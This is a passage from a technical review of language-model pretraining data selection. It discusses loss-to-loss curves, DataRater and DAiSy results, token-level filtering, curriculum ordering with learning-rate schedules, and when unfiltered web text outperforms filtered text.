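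### Loss-to-loss curves

Plotting one loss against another makes this test easier to apply. Each checkpoint is a point, with its loss on general text on one axis and on educational text on the other. The random run traces a curve as both losses fall, and the test is whether the selected run stays on that curve.

*LLMs on the Line* examines such curves with more than 6,000 checkpoints. The researchers fit them with a shifted power law:

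$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

Here $L_x$ and $L_y$ are one model's losses on two kinds of text, $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that training on the given data could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one part of training at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the curve. Model size, context length, the learning rate and its schedule made almost no difference. Changing the training data shifted the curve. Even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly, which suggests the test can detect fairly small changes to a pool.

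Because the learning-rate schedule hardly matters, researchers can compare checkpoints from the middle of two runs without first decaying the learning rate. Model size hardly matters either, so small random models can help trace the curve for larger ones. A straight line through Fan and Jaggi's two random FineWeb models predicts an educational loss of about 2.79 at a general loss of 2.821. The DAiSy model's educational loss was 0.51 nats below that line. With a window of 4, which selects less strictly, it was about 0.29 nats below, so stricter selection moved the model further from the baseline's curve.

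Models with the same average loss can still differ on particular kinds of text. In *LLMs on the Line*, two 417-million-parameter models had the same average loss of 3.58 over five kinds of text. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4, a cleaned collection of web text. On educational text, the FineWeb-Edu model had a loss of 2.90 and the C4 model 3.29. On the correct answers to PIQA, the C4 model's loss was 0.20 nats lower.

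Curves based on benchmark answers need more caution. Two models with different architectures, both trained on FineWeb-Edu, differed by 0.46 nats in their loss on the correct answers to ARC-Easy. Training one of them on C4 instead changed its loss by 0.52 nats, only slightly more. Before attributing a gap of that size to selection, researchers should measure how far repeated random runs scatter around their own curve.

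*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) described the performance of about 100 public models using a few underlying capabilities, and found that model families differed only in how efficiently they turned compute into those capabilities. This is close to the speed-up claim, though more general. However, developers usually train public models on broad mixtures of text, so the result is weak evidence about a selector with a narrow target.

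*LLMs on the Line* also compares whole corpora, not selections from one pool. A selector such as DAiSy changes which data it selects during training, so a model trained on that data might leave the baseline's curve and later return to it. Researchers would need to plot checkpoints from the whole run to detect this.

### DataRater and a target drawn from the pool

DataRater is a more plausible case of pure speed-up because its target is held-out text from the pool itself. Calian and colleagues trained a separate rater for each of three pools: the Pile, C4, and C4/noclean, a less filtered version of C4. They chose how much of each pool to discard by testing five discard rates on a 50-million-parameter model. The best rate was 75 percent for the Pile, 50 percent for C4/noclean and 10 percent for C4, and the same rates were best for larger models.

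The 1-billion-parameter model trained on selected data needed up to 46.6 percent less compute to reach the baseline's final performance, after subtracting the compute spent on filtering. Selection improved results in 73 of 84 comparisons across three pools, four model sizes and seven measures. That total is less impressive because many of the smallest models' scores were close to chance. HellaSwag accuracy, for example, was about 26 percent at 50 million parameters, and guessing gives 25 percent.

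The saving doesn't account for training the rater, which took about 58.4 percent of the compute of one 1-billion-parameter run. Even at the best saving, a developer who trained only one such model would use about 12 percent more compute than without selection. A developer who trained two would use about 17 percent less.

C4 was already clean, so selecting data from it helped little. At 1 billion parameters, the loss on C4 fell from 2.64 to 2.63, while the loss on Wikipedia rose from 2.95 to 2.97. Sometimes the model trained on selected data never reached the baseline's final performance, so Calian and colleagues could not calculate how much training selection saved. Fan and Jaggi similarly found no improvement when they selected from cleaned FineWeb pages using target data that resembled the pool.

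The published losses allow a rough version of the loss-profile test. For each pool, plotting Wikipedia loss against pool loss for the four baseline sizes gives a curve. If selection only speeds up learning, the selected models should lie on that curve. The last column below gives the Wikipedia loss predicted for a 400-million-parameter selected model by linear interpolation between the two nearest baselines.

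| Pool | Pool loss, random → selected | Wikipedia loss, random → selected | Wikipedia loss predicted by pure speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | 2.36 → 2.27 | 2.69 → 2.52 | 2.58 |
| C4/noclean | 2.04 → 1.91 | 3.35 → 3.24 | 3.24 |
| C4 | 2.92 → 2.91 | 3.20 → 3.22 | 3.19 |

On C4/noclean, the model trained on selected data lies on the baseline's curve, as expected if selection only sped up learning. The 50-million and 150-million-parameter models are also within about 0.02 nats of the curve. On the Pile, both losses fell, but the Wikipedia loss fell more than the curve predicts, by 0.06 to 0.09 nats at the three smaller sizes. The rater therefore seems to have both sped up learning and shifted it towards text like Wikipedia. The differences on C4 are too small to interpret without repeated runs.

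The shift on the Pile is unsurprising, because the rater also changes the mix of sources there. It gave low ratings to documents with broken character encodings, scanning errors, long tables of numbers or languages other than English, and some sources contain more of these than others. Much of this may be junk, but we can't tell from the average loss on the Pile whether the model got worse at something useful. If text in other languages made up 3 percent of the pool and its loss rose by 0.5 nats, the average would rise by only 0.015 nats, and a slightly larger improvement on English text would offset that.

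Separate losses for each source would settle this, but Calian and colleagues report only the loss on the Pile as a whole.

The benchmarks also somewhat influenced the method, even though they weren't its target. Calian and colleagues compared several versions of the rater on C4/noclean and chose one based on results on Wikipedia and four of the benchmarks used in their final evaluation. This is much weaker than training towards benchmark questions, but it means those results aren't a completely independent check.

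Even for C4/noclean, the match covers only two kinds of text. A convincing case would need to measure losses on more kinds and show that a longer run on randomly selected data reaches the selected model's loss on each. Researchers should train that longer run instead of extrapolating from a short one, since Mohri and colleagues found that large models, if trained for long enough, benefit even from text that looks poor.

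### Loss-matched compute

Loss-matched compute puts the difference between two runs into units that are easier to interpret than nats. For each kind of text $i$, it is the amount of compute the random baseline would need to reach the selected model's loss. Dividing by the selected run's own compute $C$ gives a factor $s_i$:

$$L_i^{\text{random}}(s_i \times C) = L_i^{\text{selected}}(C)$$

A pure speed-up gives the same factor, above 1, for every kind of text, while reallocation gives some factors above 1 and others below.

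Kaplan and colleagues' rule that loss is proportional to compute to the power of about −0.05 gives rough estimates of the factors for the DAiSy run. The educational loss of 2.283 corresponds to about nine times the baseline's compute, and the general loss of 2.821 to about a fifth of it. The true factors could be quite different, because the rule applies to models whose size grows with compute. But one factor must be above 1 and the other below, whatever the exponent.

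*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses this measure to study what happens when developers deliberately remove a subject. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, trying to keep them from learning medicine without harming other subjects. A classifier marked individual medical tokens. One method left those tokens in the text but ignored the model's loss on them, while a stricter method replaced them with a placeholder and ignored the loss there too. For comparison, they trained other models after removing whole medical documents.

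The matching compute comes from the baseline's compute-to-loss curve. For the largest model, removing tokens slowed medical learning by a factor of more than 7,000, while removing documents slowed it by about 30. The 7,000 figure is probably imprecise. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, the largest model uses only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest, so a factor of 7,000 is outside the range of the finished baselines.

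More important for telling faster from different learning, the slowdown grew with scale. Suppose that loss on medical text follows $aC^{-\alpha}$ for unfiltered models and $bC^{-\beta}$ for filtered ones. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

The slowdown is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, and grows with compute if $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. With $\beta = 0.7\alpha$, for example, a thousand times more compute makes the slowdown about eight times larger. The filtered models had a smaller exponent on medical text, so filtering out medicine changed how loss on that text scaled with compute.

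Performance fell much less on other subjects. The token-filtered models did slightly worse on biology questions, which are close to medicine, but no worse on other science or on non-scientific subjects. In separate runs with 521-million-parameter models, filtering tokens gave a lower biology loss than filtering documents at the same medical loss. But scoring smaller pieces of text isn't always better. Calian and colleagues tried token-level weights for DataRater and got better results by filtering whole sequences.

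A growing gap can also appear within a single run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tracks models that learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. With 650 million parameters, the stronger of two filters raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.058 nats after 25,000 steps and by 0.147 after 150,000. The increase on other proteins stayed below 0.006 nats throughout. The researchers hid the same parts of each sequence at every checkpoint, which removed one source of noise. Under a simple power law, a constant slowdown would produce a shrinking gap, because the loss curve flattens as training goes on. The growing gap therefore suggests that the slowdown increased during training.

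### Matching the rest of what a model knows

Another approach is to compare models with the same background loss, meaning their loss on held-out text outside the subject of interest. Marosi and Antal (2026) do this in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. When models are matched this way, a difference between them in that subject can't come from one having made more general progress.

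Their most detailed experiments use models that predict chess moves. The researchers measured competence at escaping check as the probability a model gave to legal escapes, divided by the total it gave to those escapes and to moves that left the king in danger. Some models learned from only 10 percent of the positions in which the player was in check. To reach a competence of 0.70, these models needed a background loss 0.40 nats lower than a fully trained model did. Removing the same proportion of training targets at random caused no such delay, so the effect depended on which targets the models missed.

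Reweighting had the same effect as selection here. Giving every in-check position a weight of 0.1 produced the same competence as keeping 10 percent of them at full weight.

A model can also learn part of a skill from other data. Marosi and Antal express this with a quantity $\tau$, which measures how much the rest of the data teaches compared with the skill's own examples. If a filter keeps a fraction $f$ of those examples, the model learns roughly as if it had kept

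$$\frac{f + \tau}{1 + \tau}$$

Early in chess training, $\tau$ was about 0.15, so keeping 10 percent of the examples had the effect of about 22 percent. Later, $\tau$ fell to about 0.015, and the same examples had the effect of only about 11 percent. The other data made up for less of what was missing as training went on, which helps explain why the effects of filtering can grow. Without fitted constants, the formula worked well for this chess skill and for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter language model, but it was less accurate for several other skills.

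The researchers also cut documents about the programming language Rust to 3 percent of their normal share. At equal background loss, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data predicted Rust terms with 52 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for a model trained on unfiltered data. This is good evidence that data selection can change what fairly large models learn.

It is weaker evidence about utility scores, which usually shift many subjects slightly instead of nearly removing one. Neither Calian and colleagues nor Fan and Jaggi report the compute needed to reach a given loss in each subject, and their largest models have only 1 billion and 720 million parameters, respectively. It is therefore still unknown whether utility-based selection causes a growing slowdown in neglected subjects.

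### Agreement on individual questions

Two models can have the same benchmark score but answer different questions correctly. On PIQA, the DAiSy run with the educational target scored 72.6 percent and the random baseline scored 72.4 percent. The two models may have given nearly the same answers, or the DAiSy model may have gained on some questions and lost on others.

To distinguish these possibilities, researchers can compare the selected model with an equally accurate checkpoint trained on randomly chosen data, counting the questions that both get right or both get wrong. They also need to compare two random-data runs with different seeds, because even models trained on similar data disagree on some questions. Suppose each model answers 60 percent of 1,000 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, two models would agree on 52 percent of the questions. If the two random-data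 runs agree on 85 percent, then 84 percent agreement between them and the selected model would give no sign that it learned anything different, while 72 percent would be strong evidence that it did.

The questions on which the models disagree can show what changed. If the model trained on selected data mostly gains on school science and loses on household tasks, the cause is probably reallocation. If its gains and losses have no clear pattern, they may reflect something harder to identify, such as writing style. This comparison requires the models' answers to individual questions, but the published results for DataRater and DAiSy give only the average for each benchmark.

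### Distant tasks and rare facts

Testing a model on tasks at different distances from the target can show how far the effects of selection spread. The medical filtering experiment did this by testing medicine, then biology, then unrelated subjects. For an educational target, a similar series might run from school science to news, then to fiction and casual conversation. A lower score on any of these than that of a model trained for the same length on randomly selected data would be evidence of reallocation. The absence of a drop would be weaker evidence for a pure speed-up, since the model could have become worse at something the researchers didn't test.

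Rare facts need a separate test because they barely affect average loss. If they make up 0.01 percent of the tokens in a held-out set and the loss on those tokens rises by 3 nats, the average rises by only 0.0003 nats. Nait Saada and colleagues note that small high-quality sets lack diversity, so a strict filter could remove many such facts while improving nearly every benchmark.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) offers a ready-made test, ElephantBench. Its developers split a web corpus into documents that a standard quality filter would keep and documents it would remove. From the removed part, they picked facts that appear in only a handful of documents and wrote questions that models have to answer from memory. They concentrated on facts for which reliable sources give conflicting accounts, so the test measures both whether a model remembers a fact at all and whether it knows the different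 versions.

A small experiment would need its own version of this test. A model trained on a random 1 percent of the pool has only about a 5 percent chance of seeing a fact that appears in five documents. Both the random model and the selected model would therefore fail most questions, whatever the selector did. Researchers could instead use facts from documents that the random model read and the selector rejected. Those questions would favour the random model by design, so the test should also include equally rare facts that only the selected model saw. Comparing the two sets would show how well each model remembers what it read. Questions drawn at random from the whole pool would show which model knows more rare facts overall.

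## Which data helps at which stage of training

A model may learn something useful from a document early in training but nothing from the same document 100,000 steps later. OPUS, DAiSy and MATES therefore update their scores during training, while DataRater gives each document one permanent rating. Updating scores takes compute, so it is worthwhile only if documents' values change enough to alter which ones the selector should keep.

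### Movement towards the final parameters

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, looked for changes in which documents are influential as training progresses. They analysed 18 training runs of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, covering models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and using 154 saved checkpoints from each run. Their measure counts a document as influential if training on it moves the parameters towards their final values in that run, so it doesn't need a target set.

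Let $\theta^*$ stand for the final parameters and $\Delta$ for the change made by one training step. The influence of the step is the fall in squared distance to $\theta^*$:

$$\|\theta^* - \theta_t\|^2 - \|\theta^* - \theta_{t+1}\|^2 = 2\langle \Delta, \theta^* - \theta_t \rangle - \|\Delta\|^2$$

The first term on the right is positive when the step points towards the final parameters, and the second penalises large steps. For a single document under plain gradient descent, $\Delta = -\eta g_x$, so the first term becomes $2\eta \langle g_x, \theta_t - \theta^* \rangle$. Apart from the factor of 2, this is the first-order utility formula with $\theta_t - \theta^*$ in place of the target gradient.

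At each stage of the 1.4-billion-parameter run, the researchers scored 100 text samples from each of 26 subjects. In the first half of training, science and computing made up a large share of the least influential 5 percent. Later, their share of that group fell and literature's rose, while science and computing became more common among the most influential 5 percent. Difficult text had its greatest influence in the middle of training, which doesn't fit a simple progression from easy to hard.

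The pattern also depended on model size. In the models with 70 and 160 million parameters, science and computing text became more common among the least influential samples towards the end of training. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models go through the same stages more slowly, but confirming this would require longer training runs.

A high score on this measure doesn't mean that a document improved the model. The influences of all the steps add up to $\|\theta^* - \theta_0\|^2$, the squared distance between the starting and final parameters, however good the final model is. In a run trained only on spam, the spam would account for the entire total. The measure also can't show whether a different mix of data would have led to a better model. It weights every parameter equally, although some affect the model's predictions much more than others.

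When the researchers used the parameters from step 30,000 as the endpoint instead of the final parameters, the new rankings had an average correlation of −0.55 with the original rankings. But four of the five training intervals they compared came after step 30,000, and for those intervals, moving towards the new endpoint meant going backwards through training. So we can't infer from the negative correlation how documents would rank in a run that ended at step 30,000.

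The shift from literature to science also didn't appear consistently when the researchers scored the same samples by how well their gradients aligned with those of held-out text on one subject. When that subject was science, science samples were strongly overrepresented among the top scorers early in training. A developer who wants a model to be good at science therefore shouldn't take the original result as a reason to save science text for later. The researchers also didn't train any models on a changed mix of data, so the study doesn't show what such a change would do.

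### How quickly utility scores go out of date

Yu and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they measured each document's effect on the target loss. They fitted predictors to utilities measured at step 10,000 or step 50,000 of a random run and did not update them afterward. The rank correlation between a fixed predictor's scores and the measured utilities stayed below 0.5 throughout training, compared with about 0.7 for the regularly refitted predictor at step 40,000. The drop in accuracy from using a fixed predictor was largest early in training.

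Some of that gap may have other causes. The refitted predictor kept receiving new labels, so it may have done better partly because it had more of them. A single document's measured utility also depends on the exact parameter values at that step, which change a lot between steps while the learning rate is high.

Researchers could separate this noise from real change by measuring the same documents at two checkpoints 100 steps apart and at two checkpoints 20,000 steps apart. If the measurements had a correlation of 0.6 over the short gap and 0.5 over the long one, most of the disagreement over the long gap would have little to do with what the model had learned in between.

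It is less clear how much accuracy refitting adds. DsDm, an earlier method that Yu and colleagues used for comparison, has the same LAMBADA target but computes its scores only once, from an already trained model. At 410 million parameters, the average gain over random selection on nine benchmarks was 0.4 points for DsDm and 1.3 points for MATES.

The 0.9-point difference between the methods reflects both refitting and their different ways of estimating utility. The published standard errors for the nine benchmarks imply a standard error of about 0.45 points for each average and up to about 0.6 points for the difference between two averages. The 0.9-point difference is therefore modest evidence for updating the scores.

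DataRater's results show that a rating can help even if it never changes. Much of what it removed was damaged text, which is unlikely to be useful at any stage. Updating the ratings probably matters more when a selector is meant to find material the model hasn't learned yet.

### Separating selection from order

A selector that updates its scores affects both which documents the model trains on and when. Studies of curriculum learning, in which developers order the training data, usually from easy to hard, help to separate these effects.

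In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models, most with 500 million parameters, on curricula based on several measures of difficulty. Some curricula gave their best results before the end of training, when the models had not yet been trained on the hardest documents. The benefit might therefore have come from leaving those documents out.

To test whether the order of documents mattered, the researchers shuffled the documents a model had read up to its best checkpoint and trained a new model on them. They did this for each of three curricula. The shuffled runs beat the random baseline but did worse than the ordered runs, so both the choice of documents and their order seem to have helped. The effect of order may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the checkpoint where the ordered run scored highest, and some of that score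 may have been luck.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and changed only the order of the documents. One curriculum sorted text by the age at which people usually learn its words, another by word frequency and a third by the variety of its verbs.

The researchers tested whether a curriculum changes the phases a model goes through or only the data it reads during each one. They computed 14 statistics of the model's weights at every checkpoint, then fitted a hidden Markov model, which groups checkpoints into recurring phases and estimates how training runs move between them. The 14-million-parameter models went through the same sequence of phases under every data ordering, but the time they spent in each phase varied with the ordering.

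This is weak evidence that order affects only the timing of learning. The analysis allowed just five phases and fitted them to all the runs together, so it could easily miss differences within a phase. Statistics about weights are also a poor measure of what a model knows.

Grammar tests showed larger differences. Across models with 14 to 410 million parameters, sorting the documents by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of *wh*-question by about 9 points on average. Sorting them by word frequency lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers, such as "at most", by about 14 points. Because all the models were trained on the same documents, these results suggest that order alone can cause reallocation.

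The effects may not hold for large models, since the gain on *wh*-questions disappeared at 410 million parameters. Sorting also changed when each source appeared in training. The frequency ordering, for example, put more code early and more general web text late. The differences may therefore come from the order of topics rather than the difficulty of the words.

### Why good data placed last can be wasted

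The order of documents would affect training even if each document's value stayed the same, because the learning rate scales every update. Documents used late in training have less effect on the parameters if the learning rate has fallen. With a constant learning rate, the last tenth of training accounts for 10 percent of the sum of the learning rates over all steps. That share is 1 percent with a linear decay to zero and about 0.16 percent with a cosine decay to zero.

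In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, with the same documents either in random order or sorted from the lowest to the highest DCLM quality score. With a constant learning rate, sorting lowered the validation loss substantially. The benefit shrank as they decayed the learning rate over a longer period or to a lower final value. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, in percent.

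| Learning-rate schedule | Random order | Best data last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 | +0.60 |
| Constant, then decay | 50.56 | 50.34 | −0.22 |
| Constant, with checkpoint merging | 49.94 | 50.95 | +1.01 |

The last row uses curriculum model averaging, which keeps the learning rate high while the model trains on the best documents, then merges the last six checkpoints. Sorting helped most with this method, although the best sorted run was only 0.39 points ahead of the best randomly ordered one. The validation loss may exaggerate the benefit of sorting, because the validation text was high-quality, like the documents the sorted runs trained on last.

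The best final learning rate was about a third of the peak for sorted data and close to zero for randomly ordered data. Researchers who tune each arm separately should therefore tune the final learning rate as well as the peak, or they may miss the benefit of a selector that finds its best documents late in training.

Placing good data early has a different disadvantage, because later training partly overwrites its effect. With AdamW, weight decay shrinks the parameters by a factor of $1 - \eta_j \lambda$ at each step $j$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. By the end of training, the update from step $i$ still contributes to the parameters with a weight proportional to

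$$\eta_i \prod_{j>i} (1 - \eta_j \lambda)$$

The factor $\eta_i$ gives more weight to steps with a high learning rate, and the product gives more weight to steps near the end of training. If training lasts 50,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.001, with $\lambda = 0.1$, an update made halfway through has about 8 percent of the weight of one made at the end. The early update may still matter indirectly, because it changed the gradients that followed.

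*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) uses this formula to predict where in training to put the best data. A re-evaluation curve shows the finished model's loss on each training batch, in training order. The model retained more from the stages where the curve is low. The researchers predict the curve's shape by combining the formula with an adjustment for how far training had progressed at each step.

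To test the idea, the researchers trained 610-million-parameter models on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of code-rich text. For each learning-rate schedule, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich text in a different tenth of training. In every case, the model with the lowest loss on code was the one trained on this text where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. When the learning rate dropped to 1 percent of its peak after 70 percent of training, the best place for the code-rich text was just before the drop.

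Bergsma and colleagues also offer an explanation for a result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Extra training on school mathematics problems at the end of pre-training greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score but not the 405-billion-parameter model's. The larger model trained on the problems for only about three steps, with a learning rate already close to zero, so it could have learned very little from them. It may also have had less left to learn.

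The most systematic evidence comes from *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), a study of more than 250 runs. In the main experiments, the researchers trained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. They either mixed the mathematical text in early or saved it for the end.

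When the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, mixing in mathematical text earlier gave the lowest loss on such text. When the rate stayed constant, saving the mathematical text for the end worked best, though this raised the loss on web text. Keeping the rate high after adding the mathematical text and lowering it only near the end gave the best results. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the length of the decay, the best length was between 10 and 40 percent of the period that included mathematical text.

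This helps to explain a result in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which tested adding more curated data in the last 10 percent of a small language model's training. The extra data gave the best score of the four runs when the learning rate was held constant and then decayed over that last tenth. With a cosine schedule, adding the data gave a slightly lower score than leaving it out.

The team suggests that the cosine schedule left the learning rate too low for the model to adapt to the new data. The difference in learning rates supports this explanation. If both schedules fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 and the late decay is linear, the average learning rate over the last tenth of training is about five times as high with the late decay as with the cosine schedule.

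Some developers now combine a planned data order with checkpoint merging. Tian and colleagues report that merging beat ordinary learning-rate decay by 5.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when high-quality data came at the end of training. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model trained on a tight budget. After a normal decay, its developers applied curriculum model averaging by resuming from a late checkpoint at a fixed learning rate and averaging six checkpoints from the continuation.

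They also trained three versions that help separate the effects of the method's parts. One shuffles the data and decays the learning rate, another keeps the decay but uses the planned order, and a third adds the constant-rate continuation without averaging. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of order.

### Swapping selected and random data

To find out whether early selection leaves a lasting trace, researchers can divide training into two halves and swap the data at the midpoint. This takes four runs, shown here with invented losses on the target text:

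| First half | Second half | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 3.20 |
| Selected | Random | 3.17 |
| Random | Selected | 3.05 |
| Selected | Selected | 3.00 |

In this example, selecting data only in the first half of training lowers the final loss by 0.03 nats, while selecting only in the second half lowers it by 0.15 nats. Most of the benefit of early selection has therefore faded by the end of training, and a developer could save scoring compute by starting the selector later. The developer would still need repeated runs to confirm the 0.03-nat difference.

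The two mixed runs should use the same documents, so that only the order differs. If the selector updates during training, researchers can save a list of its choices and use that list in both runs. The learning rate should stay constant through both halves. Every run should then finish with the same random documents while the rate decays, which makes it less likely that a run will score higher only because its selected text came last. Each first half is shared by two runs, so all four take about as much compute as three full runs, plus the decay.

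A lasting effect of early selection can still come from faster learning alone. If selection only doubles the speed of learning, a model trained on 50 billion selected tokens and then 50 billion random ones should match a model trained on $2 \times 50 + 50 = 150$ billion random tokens on every kind of text. If it does worse on every kind, some of the early gain has faded. If it does better on some kinds and worse on others, early selection has changed what the model learned.

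A smaller experiment can test whether scores need updating. Researchers save one list of documents that the selector chose early in training and another that it chose late. They train on each list from both an early and a late checkpoint of the random run, using the same number of steps each time. If the early list works better from the early checkpoint and the late list works better from the late one, the value of the documents has changed during training. If the late list works better from both, the selector has improved, and developers could use its latest scores throughout training.

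Published studies have carried out parts of the full swap. MATES starts with random data and then switches to selected data, and Yu and colleagues don't report the reverse order. Bergsma and colleagues came closer to a full swap by moving the same text through ten positions, but they chose that text for its code content, not by utility score.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an early curriculum has a lasting effect. They trained one model on 10 billion tokens of documents sorted by the variety of their vocabulary, and another on the same documents in random order. They then trained both models on the same 10 billion tokens of new, shuffled text. The model that started with the curriculum reached 2.6 percent higher accuracy. This suggests that the order of early training data can have a lasting effect, at least with the constant learning rate used in these runs.

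None of these studies ran all four combinations with documents chosen by utility score, so they don't show how much of a utility-based selector's final advantage comes from its choices in the first half of training.

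## Whether the difference lasts with more compute and later training

Suppose a model trained on 100 billion tokens of selected text matches a random baseline trained on 150 billion. Selection may have given it a one-off head start of 50 billion tokens, which would equal only 5 percent more training once both models have trained on a trillion. Or selection may make every token as useful as 1.5 randomly chosen ones, and the lead would still equal 50 percent more training at a trillion tokens. The gap in nats shrinks in both cases because loss curves flatten, so researchers have to calculate the loss-matched compute factor at several budgets to tell them apart. The factor can also fall below 1, which means that the model trained on selected text needs more compute than the baseline to reach the same loss.

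### When the unfiltered pool wins

Mohri and colleagues found such a reversal. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from the 240-trillion-token collection of web text, which is almost entirely uncleaned, and applied five standard filters to the sample.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
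| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters above and several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

The study's models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model for many lengths, with a separate learning-rate schedule for each length and a tuned weight decay. They then averaged the loss over C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of machine-written educational texts.

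The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six datasets at low compute and the best at high compute. With models of 330 million parameters or more, it overtook all five filtered datasets once training was long enough, and it did so sooner with larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37 nats, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. With the 15-million-parameter model, four of the five filtered datasets were still ahead after 100 billion training tokens, and the unfiltered sample didn't seem likely to catch up.

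The pattern was the same on each of the three kinds of text, so the unfiltered sample's lead didn't come from gains on general text that outweighed losses on educational text.

Much of the reversal probably happens because the filtered text runs out and has to be repeated. A run of 10 billion tokens goes through the unfiltered sample about 15 times but through the DCLM-Baseline text about 700 times. As a check, Mohri and colleagues increased the filtered text from 14 million to 100 million tokens, and the unfiltered sample still did better with a large enough model and enough training. But 100 million tokens is only 15 percent of the size of the unfiltered sample. The experiment is good evidence about how best to use a fixed pool, but it doesn't show that a rejected page is as useful as an accepted one when both are new to the model.

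### Why larger models can use poor text

To test how bad text could be and still help, the researchers shuffled the words within other web pages and added those pages to the sample. The shuffled pages held up to eight times as many tokens as the sample. Any amount of shuffled text made a model with 15 million parameters worse. For a model with 330 million, every amount except the largest gave a lower loss than the original sample alone after about 11 billion training tokens. The run with the largest amount was still improving when training stopped at 100 billion tokens.

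A shuffled page about France still contains "Paris" and "Seine", so a model can learn from it which words appear together. Pages of randomly generated strings contain no related words. They also hurt small models, but the harm nearly disappeared as models grew.

Shuffled text did do lasting harm to predictions at the very start of documents. When the training data also included shuffled text twice the size of the sample, the model lost its advantage in predicting a document's first token. At that point, nothing shows whether the page is shuffled, so the prediction has to allow for both possibilities. This agrees with the earlier calculation of ideal predictions, in which changing the mix of documents had the most effect where the context didn't yet reveal the document's type.

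Mohri and colleagues explain the role of model size with a much simpler system, a matrix that predicts outputs from inputs. The data come from several tasks whose inputs never overlap, and each task involves one pattern. A matrix of rank $r$ can represent at most $r$ independent patterns. If $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the strengths of the patterns in the training data, the lowest possible error is

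$$\sum_{j > r} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

The matrix learns the $r$ strongest patterns and misses the rest. Suppose 70 percent of the data is junk with one pattern, 30 percent is useful text with another, and the two patterns are unrelated but otherwise equally strong. Then $\sigma^2$ is 0.7 for the junk and 0.3 for the useful text. A rank-1 matrix learns only the junk pattern, but if the junk is filtered out, it learns the useful one instead. A rank-2 matrix learns both patterns even without the filter, so filtering makes no difference.

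This explains why junk stops hurting, but not why shuffled pages helped, because in this system nothing learned from one task is useful for another. The calculation also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't account for repetition.

Text that gives wrong answers is a different problem from text that is merely poor. A second calculation by Mohri and colleagues treats a well-trained model as taking a vote among similar training examples. Let $P$ be the share of those examples that give the right answer, and let $\rho$ be the share of wrong examples the filter keeps divided by the share of right examples it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on the right answer by

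$$-\ln\big(P + (1-P)\rho\big)$$

A filter that keeps half of the right examples and a tenth of the wrong ones has $\rho = 0.2$. It lowers the loss by 0.39 nats if 60 percent of the examples were right before filtering, but by only 0.04 nats if 95 percent were. More training or a larger model would not remove this benefit, because a model that fits its data perfectly also fits the errors in it.

To estimate $P$ for the web, the researchers matched pages to MMLU questions in four subjects by keyword and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. Most pages did neither. Among the rest, supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1 in every subject. At 12 to 1, even a perfect filter would lower the loss by only about 0.08 nats. But the subjects were academic, such as astronomy and medical genetics, and the ratio could be much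 lower for topics on which false claims are popular.

### Extrapolating to the whole web

With a larger pool, a model trained on the unfiltered text takes longer to overtake one trained on the filtered version. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text beat the best RefinedWeb result after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model beat it with the smallest pool but not with the largest.

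Mohri and colleagues used such crossing points to estimate how much compute it would take for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text with the full pool of 240 trillion tokens. They fitted one line that assumes 600 training tokens per parameter and another that assumes four passes over the pool. Both lines give a crossing point near $10^{30}$ operations. They also cite an estimate that leading models are pre-trained with about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, one two-thousandth of that, and a forecast that training runs will reach $10^{29}$ by 2030.

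The two lines describe very different training runs, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. By the rule $C \approx 6ND$, a run of $10^{30}$ operations with 600 tokens per parameter would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters and make around 42 passes over the pool. With the same compute, a run limited to four passes would need a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

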